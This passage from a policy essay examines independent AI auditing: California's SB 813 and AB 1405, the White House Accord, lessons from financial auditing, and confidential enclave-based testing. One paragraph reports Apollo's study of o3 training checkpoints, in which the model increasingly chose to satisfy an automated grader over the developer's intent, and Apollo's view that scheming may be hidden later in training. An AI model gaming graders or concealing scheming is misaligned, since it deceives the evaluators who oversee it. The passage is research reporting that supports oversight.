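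The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but it must now have one, and it must share at least part of the report. Outsiders will therefore know each year that a report exists. Nearly all the tests that developers now arrange lack that guarantee.

### California

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about the people who do the checking. Neither obliges a developer to be checked.

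The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for expert evaluators, called independent verification organisations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 2028 a state agency has to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending it. An evaluator could lose its designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay the evaluator a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

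Designated evaluators report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of material and justify removing it. But these reports describe the evaluator, and the law does not require anyone to publish the evaluator's findings about a model.

Earlier versions of the bill were stronger. Under one, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by a designated body had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Another, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have had a state commission write a minimum compliance standard and an "advanced safety standard". The final law has neither provision, and an audit is now only relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

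Dropping the presumption gives developers less reason to hire a designated evaluator, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing of his bill, calls the framework voluntary. But a certificate that protected its owner in court would have been worth a lot of money, so developers would have had good reason to look for whoever granted it most easily.

The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more directly. From January 2029 nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), such an audit assesses the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A registered auditor has to follow several rules on independence:

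- It cannot have a financial or business relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit is allowed.
- It cannot audit systems or controls that it helped to design or run.
- It cannot assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit cannot look for a job at the client until they have finished.

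An earlier version would have made auditors wait 12 months before joining a company they had audited. The final version has no waiting period, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later.

A relationship like Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might disqualify a firm under the first rule. But Accenture's work as an embedded evaluator is probably not a covered audit, because it involves testing models and safeguards, not certifying compliance with state law. For the same reason, the registration rule would not apply to a red team hired to break a model.

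AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must list any important gaps in access and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. The law protects an auditor's employees who report their own firm's violations to the state, but not employees who report a danger they find at the client, so the gap that California's SB 53 left for outside testers remains.

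### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could legally dismiss its auditor after a harsh report, though doing so would break a promise to the president, which may matter a good deal if the company wants federal contracts.

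### How the government measures compare

| | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who receives the full report? | What does the public see? | What if the developer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Left open | "Adequate" access, information and time | EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality terms allow | A summary, where needed to manage the risks | It must show another way of complying with the AI Act |
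| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission | API or other technical means, including source code | Commission | Left to the Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Access rules set by the law | Developer; state authorities get a copy, possibly redacted | Redacted report or summary | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
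| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer may pay, but not by result | None | Not specified | Criteria for designating evaluators | Nothing |
| California AB 1405 | Client | Client may pay a reasonable fee | None, but the report must list gaps | Client | The auditor's registration details | Nothing under this law |
| White House Accord | Developer | Not settled by law | None in law | Not settled by law | Not settled by law | No legal penalty |

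The two EU measures apply to adversarial testing of models, while the Illinois audit and AB 1405 apply to compliance. SB 813 falls between these groups because a designated evaluator must be able to assess an AI system's risks, which could well involve attacking the system. However, no developer has to request an assessment.

A compliance audit can still help red teamers. Suppose a developer's framework promises 20 days of outside biological testing before each launch, but the developer allows only 15. An Illinois auditor could report the broken promise, and the developer would have to explain it. But if a rival promises only "appropriate" testing and allows two days, the auditor might find nothing wrong, even though the rival allowed far less testing. If the law punishes companies for breaking their own policies but sets few requirements for what those policies contain, their lawyers will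 advise them to promise as little as possible.

The law could fix this by setting a minimum, such as a number of days, a level of access or a list of dangers to test for. AEF-1 and the assurance levels could supply the wording. But a legislature can take years to amend a law, and a sensible minimum for today's models may be useless for the next ones. It would be better to let a regulator update the minimum by rule than to fix it in statute.

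### Too few evaluators, and young methods

Business groups have argued that it is too early for such laws. Citizen Portal reports that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature". She told legislators that AI auditing lacks objective standards and any professional framework for judging auditors, so a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust. Her description of the field is sound. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports, based on surveys of the field, that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that most of the work takes place in well-resourced countries and institutions.

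Strict licensing could make the shortage worse. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, warned in *Ecosystem Requirements* that overly stringent credentials could artificially limit the number of evaluators. METR's best testers might have no professional qualifications, while a large firm could easily collect certificates. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities, so that a group of biologists could qualify for biological tests without knowing about network security. They would also let audit firms subcontract or work in consortia.

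The shortage is less severe for compliance audits, since accountants already know how to check a company's records against a rule. AB 1405 makes it easy for them to enter the market by treating licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards as meeting its independence requirements. This may supply enough auditors to meet the demand the law creates, but it won't produce more people who can tell whether a model would help someone make a virus, since laws that require only compliance audits will mostly direct money to compliance auditors.

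Technical methods are immature too. Evaluators usually test the final checkpoint, and Apollo argues that this may be too late. According to MINT Lab, Apollo expects a tendency to scheme to appear partway through training and then stop showing, because the model has learned to hide it or the developer has trained away the signs. Apollo tested checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training, giving the model a choice between satisfying an automated grader's criteria and doing what the developer wanted. In one scenario about breaking promises, the model chose the grader's criteria 40% of the time at an earlier checkpoint and 87% of the time at a later one, a change that testing either checkpoint alone would have missed.

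This single scenario in a modified model does not show that released models scheme, but it suggests that a law guaranteeing access to "the model" may not give outsiders the access they need. Apollo wants outsiders to see intermediate checkpoints, training data and records of how staff responded to warning signs.

Waiting for mature methods would slow their development, because evaluators improve their methods by using them, and they need access to do so. A better reply to the Chamber of Commerce is to require audits but limit what auditors can claim. AB 1405's rule that auditors list what they did not assess would help, and so would giving findings an expiry date.

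### What financial auditing suggests

Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who spoke for AB 1405 at the same hearing, compared AI audits to audited accounts, without which "businesses would not work". The comparison is encouraging in one respect, because companies routinely show their auditors very sensitive information, and the public relies on the auditors' opinions without seeing that information.

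Financial auditing shows how much has to be in place to keep outside reviewers independent. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor, so managers do not choose who checks their work. The partner who leads the audit has to step aside after five years, and members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

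Clients still pay their auditors, and the inspections suggest that these safeguards only partly work. In 2023 the PCAOB's staff found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts were not necessarily wrong. The rate across all audits is also probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky. Still, many auditors in an old profession with detailed standards and regular inspections sign opinions they have not fully supported, so new AI auditors with looser rules are unlikely to do better.

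If nobody inspects the auditors, these figures are the strongest argument against a law like Illinois's. A box-ticking audit would let a developer advertise its compliance while its models went untested. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. California's two laws contain a weak form of this, since the state can suspend a designation or strike an auditor off its registry. But investigations under AB 1405 depend on someone reporting misconduct, whereas PCAOB inspectors examine audits that nobody has complained about.

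Who selects the auditor may matter more than who pays. MINT Lab quotes Brundage, who suggests a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" and is also interested in pooled funding. He sees financial auditing as a warning of how auditors can drift into depending on clients' money. The Gujarat experiment partly supports him, but it changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them. A modest first step would be to copy Sarbanes-Oxley and have independent directors choose the evaluator. They are still part of the company, but they have less to lose from a delayed launch than the executives do.

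### Keeping secrets during an audit

Compulsory audits would give more people access to unreleased models, which developers fear will lead to leaks. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists ordinary precautions, such as background checks, developer-managed computers, activity logs and access limited to what the work requires. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes and records can undermine the assessment. An evaluator may hesitate to write down a half-formed suspicion on a company laptop if the company logs every keystroke. One compromise would be to let evaluators keep encrypted notes on the developer's premises.

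A 2026 experiment showed that some tests need no such trust. AVERI wanted to try unpublished test questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Normally either Google would see the questions, because they arrive through its API, or AVERI would have to receive a copy of the model. MINT Lab explains how they avoided both:

1. Google and AVERI agreed on the programs that would run.
2. Google put the encrypted model, and AVERI its encrypted questions, into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read.
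3. The enclave ran the model on the questions.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers.

AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of the company's code and relied on Google's own services to verify the enclave. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. The test used prepared questions, but red teamers change tactics after every reply, so they would probably need a more flexible arrangement.

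AVERI took no payment. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for the model, even though the technology had protected both sides' secrets and so removed the usual reason for withholding a result. Better security can make developers more willing to give evaluators access, but only a contract or a law can make them publish the results.

### Who writes the standards?

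Most people who know enough to write a standard for AI evaluation have a stake in what it contains. The developers who wrote the Frontier Model Forum's guidance kept the power to decide when outside assessment is appropriate. Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and they gain if developers must grant more time and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that could do the audits it recommends. AVERI refuses cash from the leading developers and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of those developers.

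Laws have the same problem. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026) names Fathom as the source of SB 813, meaning the organisation that proposed it. Fathom got a version of the licensing it campaigns for. The final law requires the working groups that advise the state on standards to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

Excluding all these people would leave the standards to officials who have never tested a model. Engineers from competing firms may also limit one another's bias, since each would object to a rule that favoured a rival, but they share an interest in short tests and confidential reports. The state could limit their influence by publishing drafts that name whoever proposed each change, and by giving seats to groups that sell neither models nor audits, such as consumer organisations and insurers. Insurers would be especially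 useful because they lose money if a lenient standard lets a dangerous product through.
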